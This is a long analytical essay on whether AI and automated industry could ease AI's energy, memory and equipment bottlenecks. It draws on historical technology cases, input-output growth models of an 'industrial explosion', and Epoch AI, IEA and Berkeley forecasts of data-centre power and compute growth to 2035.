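In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that Chile's nitrate deposits, the main source of nitrogen fertiliser for Europe's wheat, would run out within decades. He called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber showed the German company BASF a tabletop machine that did so in 1909, and Carl Bosch had a factory running at Oppau by 1913, well before the serious wheat shortages Crookes had expected around the 1930s.

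The reaction needs a catalyst, and Haber's choices, osmium and uranium, were too scarce or too awkward to use in a factory. Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF tried about 2,500 substances in small, identical test reactors before finding that iron with a few additives worked well. They could measure within hours how much ammonia each sample produced. The search is a good precedent for using AI to find materials, because AI could have made it much shorter. Farmers already bought nitrate, so BASF didn't have to create a market.

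Nearly half of the world's people now eat food grown with this fertiliser. As Weinberg would have predicted, the technology also brought new problems. German factories used the same process to make explosives in the First World War, and fertiliser pollutes rivers. People also overcame the nitrogen shortage by using more energy, and making ammonia now accounts for about 2 percent of the world's final energy use.

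### Shale gas

Hardly anyone promised the American shale boom. In the early 2000s, government forecasters expected the United States to import more gas, and companies built terminals to receive it. George Mitchell's company had been trying to extract gas from the Barnett Shale in Texas since 1981, with help from tax credits and government research. In the late 1990s, its engineers found that a cheap, watery fluid cracked the rock better than expensive gel. Drillers combined the fluid with horizontal wells, and shale's share of American gas production rose from about 2 percent in 2000 to roughly three-quarters in the early 2020s. Sabine Pass in Louisiana, one of the import terminals, began exporting gas in 2016.

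A single shale gas well cost a few million dollars and produced results within months, so engineers could adjust their methods from one well to the next. American landowners often own the gas under their land and receive a share of the revenue, which gave many of them a reason to allow drilling. France banned hydraulic fracturing in 2011. Poland welcomed it, but companies gave up after their test wells produced too little gas.

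### Solar panels and batteries

In 2022 Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues at Oxford compared past forecasts of solar costs with what happened. Across 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020, the average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, that compounds to a fall of 80 percent, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate. Lithium-ion battery packs became almost 90 percent cheaper over the same decade.

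The price of solar panels has fallen by around 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Early buyers, who needed power for satellites and later for remote telephone equipment, paid high prices because they had few alternatives. German subsidies later created a much bigger market, which Chinese factories supplied. Batteries similarly went from camcorders to laptops to cars, with sales in each market giving manufacturers the experience they needed to reach the next.

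But solar power also missed its early targets. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20 percent of America's energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000, and the country reached about 6 percent, mostly from dams and wood. In 1980 he signed the fusion law, citing "considerable confidence" in controlled fusion (Carter, 1980, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*). In 2000 both goals looked like failures.

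### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the change in the metals' total inflation-adjusted price by September 1990. The world's population grew by over 800 million over the decade, yet the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

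Simon argued that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead people to find more of a material, use less of it or switch to something else. Some of this happened: aluminium and plastic replaced tin in packaging, and optical fibre replaced copper in telephone networks. But prices also fell for reasons that had little to do with ingenuity. Metal prices were high in 1980 and a deep recession followed, and a cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

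Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later checked the same bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61 percent of the time. Simon could still be right about the very long run, because a price can rise in most decades and drop sharply in a few. But AI companies need metals and memory chips within a few years. Substitution may well end a shortage eventually but take at least as long as building a mine or a chip factory.

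### What separates the successes from the disappointments

| Case | Small, repeatable units | Ready buyers | Results quick to check | Few permissions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | no | yes | no | no |
| Fusion | no | yes | no | partly |
| Superconducting cables | partly | few | partly | partly |
| Savings from computing | partly | few | no | no |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | partly | yes | yes | yes |
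| American shale gas | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Solar panels and batteries | yes | at first with subsidies | yes | mostly |

Having ready buyers did the least to distinguish promises that succeeded from those that didn't, since utilities would have bought cheap nuclear or fusion power at any time since 1954. Getting results quickly distinguished them best, and small units helped partly because they produced results sooner. Fertiliser was the exception, succeeding with a large plant at Oppau, but Mittasch could do much of the learning in small reactors before BASF built it.

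Size also determines how soon learning lowers costs. In 2026 Tang and colleagues linked the large size and complexity of fusion plants to learning rates of only 2 to 8 percent. Going from one unit to a thousand takes about ten doublings, which cut the cost by 89 percent at a learning rate of 20 percent but by only 40 percent at a rate of 5 percent. A thousand 400-watt solar panels fit on a warehouse roof, but a thousand 400 MW fusion plants would have as much capacity as all the nuclear power stations in the world today.

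By these criteria, AI is most likely to deliver the promised relief through more efficient software and chips, which engineers can test in hours and companies can install without outside permission. These will reduce the memory and power each task needs, though customers will probably use up the savings. Better battery materials and solar cells are also promising because they can often go into products that factories already make, which meets Sarewitz and Nelson's condition about building on an existing technique. However, testing their durability still takes years. Grid software does well on the other criteria, but installing it requires outside permission.

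Fusion and new reactors do poorly, since even a 300 MW small modular reactor needs a large building site and a licence. If AI discovered a room-temperature superconductor in 2027 and it took as long to reach a transmission grid as the superconductors discovered in 1986 did, it would arrive in 2049. Energy savings across the economy most resemble the *SMART 2020* forecast, because they depend on thousands of separate firms and are hard to verify. I therefore expect them to fall well short of their potential, except where one company both owns the equipment and pays the energy bill, as at a steelworks.

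Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. Someone choosing them in 2000 would probably have listed solar power as a disappointment, and a working fusion plant in the 2030s would move fusion from the disappointments to the successes. Famous cases are also unrepresentative, because people forget most modest successes and quiet failures.

None of the seven technologies could do research, either, whereas an AI system can propose a catalyst, write the control software for testing it and learn from the result. If that shortens the search for designs as much as recent progress in mathematics suggests, AI could bring some slow technologies closer to the fast group, for instance by making simulations good enough to replace some test plants.

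## How fast fully automated industry could expand energy supply

Many of the delays described so far come from a shortage of people to do physical work. Transformer makers need experienced workers, and reactor builders lose their trained crews between projects. The strongest case for AI relieving its own shortages is that it could run robots that do this work, and some of those robots could build more robots. Energy supply could then grow as fast as the machines can reproduce themselves, without waiting for fusion or a new superconductor. Supporters call this an *industrial explosion*.

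### Better-directed workers, then robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published and calls a rough note. They expect AI to take over physical work later than office work, because there is much less data on how people do physical work and because building a factory takes longer than training an AI model.

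At first, people would keep doing the manual work while AI directed them. Software could watch each job through the worker's phone and give advice on every step. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. (That multiplies to twelve, which they round down.)

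A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate. The best firms are ahead partly because they employ better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the gains counts some of them twice. A transformer factory with twice the staff but the same winding machines won't make twice as many transformers. Even a twofold gain without robots would be valuable at transformer and turbine factories.

Once robots can replace human workers, they can build more robots and other machines. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that the stock of robots and other machines could double in about a year with today's physical technology, if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that value had been new buildings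 and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it earns back its price in five months. New robot factories take longer than that to build, which raises the doubling time for the number of robots to between one and two years. Doing without human engineers would make the robots cheaper and shorten the doubling time to about one year. They also expect growth to speed up as robots improve, with the growth rate doubling after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times.

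These estimates treat a dollar of one product as equal to a dollar of any other, but a biscuit factory can't produce machine tools. A better estimate has to track which industries supply which others.

### What an economy needs to copy itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does this with *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining it uses. The latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do any human job at a competitive price, a capability many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). He assumes no other new technology.

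The first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds data on the buildings and machines that each industry needs and how quickly they wear out. If people consume nothing, all output goes to materials, replacements and growth:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

- *x* is the yearly output of each industry.
- *A* is the materials and services that each industry uses up per unit of output.
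- *D* is the replacements for worn-out buildings and machines, per unit of output.
- *K* is the buildings and machines that each industry needs per unit of yearly output.
- *g* is the growth rate.

The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* at which no industry runs short of anything it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

For a single industry, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k*. Suppose that for each dollar of machines it makes, a machine shop uses 50 cents of materials (*a*) and wears out 5 cents of its own machines (*d*), and that it needs 75 cents of machines for every dollar of yearly output (*k*). Then *g* = 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 a year. Each new machine starts making others at once, so growth is continuous and the doubling time is ln 2 / *g* = 0.693/0.6 ≈ 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

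The full American tables give almost the same result. With free labour and factories running their present hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year. The real economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. More factories would also be of little use today without workers to run them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* then makes the model more realistic one step at a time. The table shows the results for factories that run day and night, as in wartime, with breaks for maintenance.

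| Assumption added | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter service, buildings 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots does little to slow growth, because they are cheap compared with the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Binder writes that the growth rate would not change significantly if robots and computing cost ten times as much, but in his own table it falls from 0.79 to 0.46. The cost of automation therefore matters more than he suggests. The lower rate still means a doubling in a year and a half, so the mistake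 doesn't undermine his main result.

### How energy payback limits growth

Building an energy system takes energy, and its *energy payback time* is how long it has to run to produce that amount. Suppose the system produces *E* units of energy a year, and each extra unit of yearly output takes *T* units to build. If all the energy goes into expansion, output rises by *E*/*T* a year. Dividing by *E* gives a growth rate of 1/*T*. Any other use of the energy lowers that rate, so:

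*g* ≤ 1/*T*

The doubling time therefore can't be shorter than *T* × ln 2, or about 0.69 *T*.

A later part of the series applies this limit to an automated economy that runs entirely on electricity from ordinary solar farms. Counting the energy used throughout the supply chain, including the factories and their machines, gives an energy payback time of 1.57 years. Electricity supply therefore can't grow faster than 1/1.57 = 0.64 a year, so it needs at least 13 months to double.

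The whole electrified economy grows at only 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. It grows more slowly than the limit because it must use some of its electricity to expand the mines, steelworks and machine shops that supply the solar farms. An automated economy that kept today's mix of fuels could grow at 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months, but it would soon use up the cheap oil and severely damage the climate.

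Solar farms also produce nothing at night. Under slightly different assumptions, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates of 0.45 a year for solar farms with four hours of batteries and 0.50 a year for nuclear plants, both at costs projected for 2030. Reliable solar power needs more than four hours of storage (Masdar's project in Abu Dhabi has nineteen), so an economy that ran on it would grow more slowly than 0.45 a year.

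Growth would still be limited if energy were free, because the economy would have to reproduce its machine tools and steelworks. In the model that uses today's fuels, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

These rates describe an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which today's economy is far from having. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but would make up 17 percent in that mix, and metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. The first years after full automation would therefore be spent largely on making machines that make other machines.

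The second part of the series models this change in 71 industries. It assumes a planner who invests for the fastest possible growth without cutting anyone's present consumption. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities expand most slowly among the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per unit of output.

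If new equipment worked immediately and nobody's consumption grew, utility output could double in 2.4 years. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to enter service, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If only 30 percent of output goes to investment and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Under the most plausible combinations of these assumptions, the first doubling takes four to five years.

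Doubling in 4.3 years means average growth of 17 percent a year, and doubling in 2.3 years means 35 percent. World electricity use grew by 3 percent in 2025. Full automation would therefore make energy supply grow much faster, but a turbine ordered on the day full automation began might still arrive before the first doubling was complete.

A real economy has no such planner, and investors could hesitate or build too much of one thing. But industry may already have shifted towards robots and machinery by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the first doubling. The model also keeps today's production methods, which suit an economy where workers are expensive. Automated firms wouldn't need offices or drivers' cabs, and they could return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. The series estimates that such changes could shorten the economy's doubling time to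 between four and eight months, assuming today's mix of fuels.

### Solar panels that last a year

The most speculative part of the series is about how quickly an energy system could reproduce with much better technology. Today's solar panels need glass and metal frames to survive outdoors for 25 years. If the energy supply doubles every few weeks, a panel soon becomes a tiny part of the total, so there is little reason to make it last. Cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy better, a point Binder also discussed on a Forethought podcast.

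The proposed panel is a plastic film like the sheeting farmers spread over fields. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Making a square metre takes about 4 megajoules. In a sunny place it produces 40 watts on average, so it generates that much energy in about 28 hours.

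The panel is only a small part of the system. Batteries made mostly from iron ore, plus a 1,000-kilometre power line, raise the payback time to about ten days. Adding the energy and time needed to build the factories gives a doubling time of 16 days. If the factories were as heavy and expensive as today's, the doubling time would be about a month.

The calculation assumes that robots are plentiful and that engineers have had decades to improve the technology. Perovskite cells would have to last a year outdoors, and nobody yet makes this kind at scale. The battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Anthropic's Claude estimated the factories' weights and construction times. The exact number of days is therefore unreliable, but the materials needed are so light that a payback time of weeks seems physically possible.

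This is a limit on growth, not a forecast. The calculation shows that energy need not stop an advanced economy from doubling in weeks, but robots and computer chips might, because their supply chains are much longer.

### Whether AI would get the power

AI uses a small share of all electricity, so supply doesn't have to double for AI's use to double. If everyone else's use stays the same, supply has to grow each year by AI's share multiplied by AI's growth rate:

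| AI's share of electricity | Supply growth needed if AI's use grows 50% a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (roughly the world in 2025) | 0.25% |
| 4% (roughly the United States) | 2% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |

Suppose full automation began in the United States when AI used 4 percent of the electricity, and AI's use kept growing by 50 percent a year. After the first 4.3-year doubling of supply, AI would use almost six times as much electricity as at the start, but only about 11 percent of the total. On these numbers, total energy supply would not limit AI for some time.

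The economy doubles this fast by using most of its new electricity to expand further. In the fastest-growing mix, data centres make up only about 0.5 percent of output, enough to control the robots. Using more power to train new AI models or answer customers' questions would leave less for the smelters and factories that build the next power plants. In the model, this use counts as consumption and slows growth.

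The long-run growth rates are therefore close. At its maximum rate of 0.48, the solar economy grows by 62 percent a year, faster than the 50 percent growth in AI-focused data centres' electricity use in 2025. Applying the table's delays and consumption to the version with four hours of batteries cuts the rate to roughly 0.22, or 24 percent a year. This is well below the data centres' 2025 growth but about the same as the 25 percent a year the IEA projects for them until 2030.

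Automation would also increase AI's own energy demand, though the amount is very hard to predict. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relies on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. On that basis, one server drawing 12 kilowatts can replace about 130 workers, and replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would take about 15 GW, which is easily manageable. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If the work took a hundred times as much computing, the servers would need 1,500 GW, more than all of the country's present generating capacity. The computing needed per task has been falling very quickly, so a requirement that high might not last long, but it could delay the start of automation.

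### Jobs that still need people

The argument depends on AI and robots being able to do nearly every job in construction, mining and manufacturing, which they can't do yet. Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough, because people have done skilled work with remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and that robots have lacked a competent controller. That is a fair point about single tasks, but a building site also requires robots to work reliably for months in mud and rain.

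Binder answers that a few tasks beyond the reach of AI would slow growth only later. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This holds if the workers can learn the remaining task quickly. If the task is commissioning a nuclear reactor, most of them can't, and the shortage could appear in the first year. His argument works much better for solar farms, where most of the work is simple and repetitive.

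### Chips as the tighter limit

Memory chips probably already limit AI's worldwide growth more than electricity does, and the most advanced processors depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would not make leading chip factories grow much faster over the following decade. This scenario is narrower than full automation because people would still do the physical work.

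In replies to readers, Binder has argued that chip factories are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more factories at once. He also acknowledged that he had not studied the problem in detail. His data can't show whether he is right, because the 2017 tables group the most advanced processors with the simple chips in a washing machine. Robots could probably use older chips for much of their work, so a shortage of the most advanced ones would slow AI more than it would hold back the growth of energy supply.

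### Permits, land and metals

In the models, new buildings enter service after an average of about six months, far less than today's waits for reactors or grid connections. Longer delays slow growth but don't stop it. With a delay of *L* years, the maximum growth rate solves *g* = *g*₀ × *e*^(−*gL*), where *g*₀ is the rate without delay. If *g*₀ is 0.79 and the delay is five years, *g* is 0.24, so the economy doubles about every three years instead of every eleven months. Even if everything took as long to get as a gas turbine does now, an economy that reinvested all its output could still grow faster than any country does today.

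Some permits might be refused outright rather than delayed. Communities that reject data centres might also object to a steelworks or a solar farm covering a whole valley. Binder accepts that regulation will slow automated industry, but thinks the industry would move to places that allowed it. He expects a state or country that let the robots in to become so much richer that others would follow or fall behind. He may well be right about factories and solar farms, which can go almost anywhere with sunlight, but copper has to be mined where it is found, as at the Resolution deposit in Arizona.

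The land needed would grow quickly too. At 40 watts per square metre, the thin panels would need an area about the size of Portugal to match the world's present electricity supply. After five more doublings, which would take under three months at the fastest rates, they would cover an area larger than Argentina. Governments would have to approve the use of all that land in less time than most now take to approve a single power line.

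Binder argues that metals would not stop growth, since mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest much. But his argument is mainly about cost, and mining also takes time to expand. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of it still in use, and mines now produce about 23 million tonnes a year. At that rate, doubling everything that contains copper would take about 35 years. An automated economy would need to double only part of this stock and could use aluminium for many wires, but it would still have to open mines far faster than anyone does now. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes the same six-month delay for a new mine as for a warehouse.

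### Who would buy the output

When some readers of the series asked who would want so many goods, Binder replied that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He added that competition between companies and countries would keep investment high, because a rival that reinvested more would soon be much larger. He estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services people receive.

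AI companies already want more electricity than they can get, so they would be among the first buyers of new supply. Weak consumer demand is therefore a poor reason to expect energy supply for AI to grow slowly. How much AI companies can pay ultimately depends on their own customers, but that is also true without robots.

### Why most economists expect much less

Economists' forecasts are lower by a factor of ten or more. Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He judged that most of the jobs AI could then affect were either of low value or too hard to automate reliably. Binder objects that this effectively freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. The objection is fair, but it also means that the two forecasts are for different levels of AI ability, so Acemoglu could be right about the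 near future even if full automation eventually produced an industrial explosion.

There is now evidence against Binder's further claim that economists mostly avoid the question by denying that AI will become so capable. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory. The economists still expected the American economy to grow by only about 3.5 percent a year, which would double it in about twenty years. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they expected AI to improve.

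Part of the gap comes from what each side measures. Economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods at their prices, and prices fall when machines make goods cheaply. The economist Ben Jones, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, points out that a single farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours in 2018, yet farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Electricity output could likewise double every few years while its share of GDP fell. Physical output is the better measure here because data centres need kilowatt-hours.

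Prices don't explain the whole gap. The economists in the survey also expected 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now. They evidently don't think firms will replace most workers even when machines can do the work. If they are right, the conditions for an industrial explosion won't exist. But they may be underestimating how strongly firms would respond to a robot that pays for itself in six weeks, since no earlier technology has offered such a quick return for nearly every job at once.

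Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the input-output tables are good evidence that machines could reproduce quickly if they needed no human workers, but they don't show whether robots will become that capable or whether governments will allow them to spread. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2100 at about 50 percent even if AI can replace human labour broadly.

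## What this implies for forecasts of compute growth

Forecasts of how capable AI will become usually assume that developers will keep adding compute at close to the recent pace. A power shortage would slow that growth but not stop it, because each new generation of chips does more work with the same electricity.

### Power, chips and algorithms

A company's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the computation it gets from each watt, so the two growth factors also multiply:

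growth in compute = growth in power × growth in computation per watt

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or about threefold a year. Their computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million, or about fourfold a year. Computing capacity per watt therefore improved by about a third each year.

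For 2026, Epoch AI expects power at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow 2.5- to 3-fold and compute to grow about fourfold again, which implies 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computation per watt. With the same efficiency gains, compute would grow only 2- to 2.4-fold a year if power growth fell to 1.5-fold. If efficiency instead improved by 40 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI hardware, compute would grow 2.1-fold. A thousandfold increase would take more than nine years at that rate, compared with five at the present fourfold pace.

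Growth would be even lower in the first year of a slowdown, at about 1.8-fold, because a fleet that expands slowly has fewer new chips in it. Owners could avoid this by replacing old chips early, but the replacements need scarce memory too.

The largest AI companies can also grow by taking a bigger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

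Algorithmic progress is a separate factor because better algorithms get the same result from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of almost threefold a year. Running models has also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work.

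### What the forecasts assume about shortages

The most detailed study of whether physical limits would stop AI's growth is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Its power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 MW. A run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 GW, because chips would be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double the work per watt, and training would last three times as long. In the study's projections, power runs short first and chips second.

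The study's power forecast has turned out too low. It projected that American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which would have meant about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW by then. If half of that was in the United States, a share Epoch AI has used in later projections, the country had more than twice what the study projected. The study relied on growth forecasts from utilities and analysts, and allotted AI only the capacity that other computing didn't need. It also forecast that planned expansion would supply enough memory, which now looks like the tighter limit worldwide until late 2027.

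Outsiders can't check the forecast for training runs because AI developers now disclose very little about their training compute. The largest known run, xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Fourfold yearly growth from there would reach the 2030 figure in late 2029.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is more pessimistic. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a new data centre takes one to two years to build and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns at one scale before paying for the next, so longer lead times also delay their decisions. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, which would postpone the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

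That slowdown hasn't begun. OpenAI's president testified that the company would triple its compute spending in 2026, whereas the article started from 2.2-fold growth. The article expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but as of June 2026 it was on course to have the world's largest computing capacity at the start of 2028, according to Epoch AI. But the argument depends most on the long wait for new chip factories, and the industry is only now reaching the scale at which that wait matters.

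*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843 TWh), or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. The researchers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiply expected equipment shipments by the power each machine draws, then add cooling. They do not account for grid power shortages or supply chain changes.

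The Berkeley figure is hard to reconcile with the IEA's central projection of 950 TWh for the whole world in 2030. If both were right, data centres outside the United States would use about 300 TWh that year, only some 50 TWh more than in 2025, even though China and the Gulf states are building many. Smith and colleagues assume that all custom AI chips go to the United States, because they have no data on chips sent elsewhere. The IEA also thinks bottlenecks make faster growth unlikely before 2030. The Berkeley figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what the United States would use if every planned server arrived and got power.

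The IEA's range for 2035, from 942 to 1,637 TWh, is wide enough to include no growth at all after 2030.

*The AI Power Surge*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, bases its scenarios on how long the investment boom lasts. If it lasts at least eight years, generative AI in the US will need 84 GW of power by 2030, up from 4 GW in 2024. In two other scenarios, the boom ends after five years, as the personal computer boom did, or after two, as the dot-com boom did. CSIS finds that finance and chips would be manageable and that power would be the most serious obstacle, but it doesn't lower the 84 GW forecast to account for this.

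Banks' forecasts of a power shortfall have a similar problem, because a data centre can't use power it doesn't get. Morgan Stanley expects demand of 97 GW by 2028 and a shortfall of 33 GW even with on-site power, which amounts to a forecast that developers will be able to power 64 GW. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' power demand to double between 2025 and 2027, according to Liu.

### Why connection requests overstate demand

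Websites that track the industry show even larger numbers. One cited by Liu lists 49 GW of American data centres in operation, 70 GW under construction and 276 GW planned. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, describes an announced data centre as a claim on power, land and political permission, not as consumption.

Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW campus and doesn't know which utility can connect it soonest. It applies to three, which adds 1,500 MW of requests to the queues, and later withdraws two of the applications. The campus fills with servers gradually, keeps some capacity in reserve and draws 250 MW on average, so the requests were six times the eventual average load. Smith and colleagues put the average use of connection capacity at around 50 percent, so their 649 TWh, an average load of 74 GW, would require 148 GW of connections.

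Forecasters made a much larger error during the internet boom. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 percent of American electricity and that computers and the internet could take half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory found that the 8 percent figure was about eight times too high, largely because it greatly overstated the power used by each piece of equipment. Investment banks and utilities repeated the claim anyway. In 2010 data centres used about 2 percent of the country's electricity.

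An eightfold error in estimates of current electricity use is now unlikely. Mytton notes that the main estimates agree on roughly 180 TWh for American data centres in 2023 and 2024. He still distrusts the highest forecasts, because companies have a strong financial reason to use less electricity per task. Forecasts can also change quickly. In successive editions of the Berkeley researchers' sources, the number of AI chips expected in 2030 fell by as much as half while expected revenue rose, because manufacturers moved to fewer, more powerful chips.

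### When the world's electricity supply would run short

AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 0.5 percent of the world's roughly 30,000 TWh. The table assumes that the world's supply keeps growing by 3 percent a year. The last column gives the first year in which AI's demand would grow by more than the world's supply, so everyone else would have to use less.

| Growth in AI's electricity use | AI's share in 2030 | AI's share in 2035 | AI needs all new supply |
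|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year (IEA projection to 2030) | 1.3% | 3.5% | 2043 |
| 50% a year (as in 2025) | 3.3% | 21% | 2033 |
| 100% a year (power for training leading models) | 14% | impossible | 2029 |

Total supply could matter somewhat earlier than the last column suggests, because other users' demand is growing too. But higher prices would raise supply growth above 3 percent, which would make the dates later. The IEA expects electricity use at all data centres to grow by less than 5 percent a year after 2030. At that pace, AI would never take most of the new supply.

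Total electricity supply is not close to limiting compute growth now. If memory makers can support 25 GW of new AI servers a year and those servers run at 70 percent of capacity, they will add about 150 TWh of demand each year, compared with the roughly 900 TWh of supply the world adds. Delivering electricity to particular places will therefore probably remain a tighter limit than total supply until the early 2030s.

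The United States could reach a national limit sooner than the world would reach a global one at the IEA's growth rate. In the forecast by Smith and colleagues, data centres account for a third of the growth in American electricity use from 2024 to 2030. If they kept growing at the 18 percent a year forecast for 2028 to 2030, they would need all of the country's new supply by about 2035.

### Three cases to 2035

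Memory makers have reportedly sold their output through 2027, so AI can do little to increase supply before then. The three cases below all start with 80 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2027, the most that memory production is likely to allow. They also assume computation per watt keeps improving by 40 percent a year.

| Case | Growth in power from 2028 | Growth in compute | AI power capacity in 2035 | Compute in 2035 compared with 2027 |
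|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief from AI | 10% a year | 1.5-fold a year | 170 GW | 32 times |
| Shorter lead times | 25% a year | 1.75-fold a year | 480 GW | 88 times |
| Full automation from 2030 | 25%, then 50% a year | 1.75-fold, then 2.1-fold a year | 1,400 GW | 260 times |

Suppliers' current plans, such as Siemens Energy's 11 percent yearly increase in transformer output, lead to the *no relief* case. AI would still improve software and help with research, but getting equipment and grid connections would take as long as it does today. If this case is happening, waits for turbines and transformers in 2029 will be about as long as in 2026, and data centres will keep opening late for lack of power.

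*Shorter lead times* extends the IEA's growth rate for AI-focused data centres by five years. The evidence for this forecast is mostly small trials, such as MISO's ten-day grid study and the Phoenix test of flexible computing. Shorter waits between application and connection across whole regions would be stronger evidence than one fast project, which may simply have had a good site. Comparing grid operators that adopt AI software with similar ones that don't would show how much of the change came from AI.

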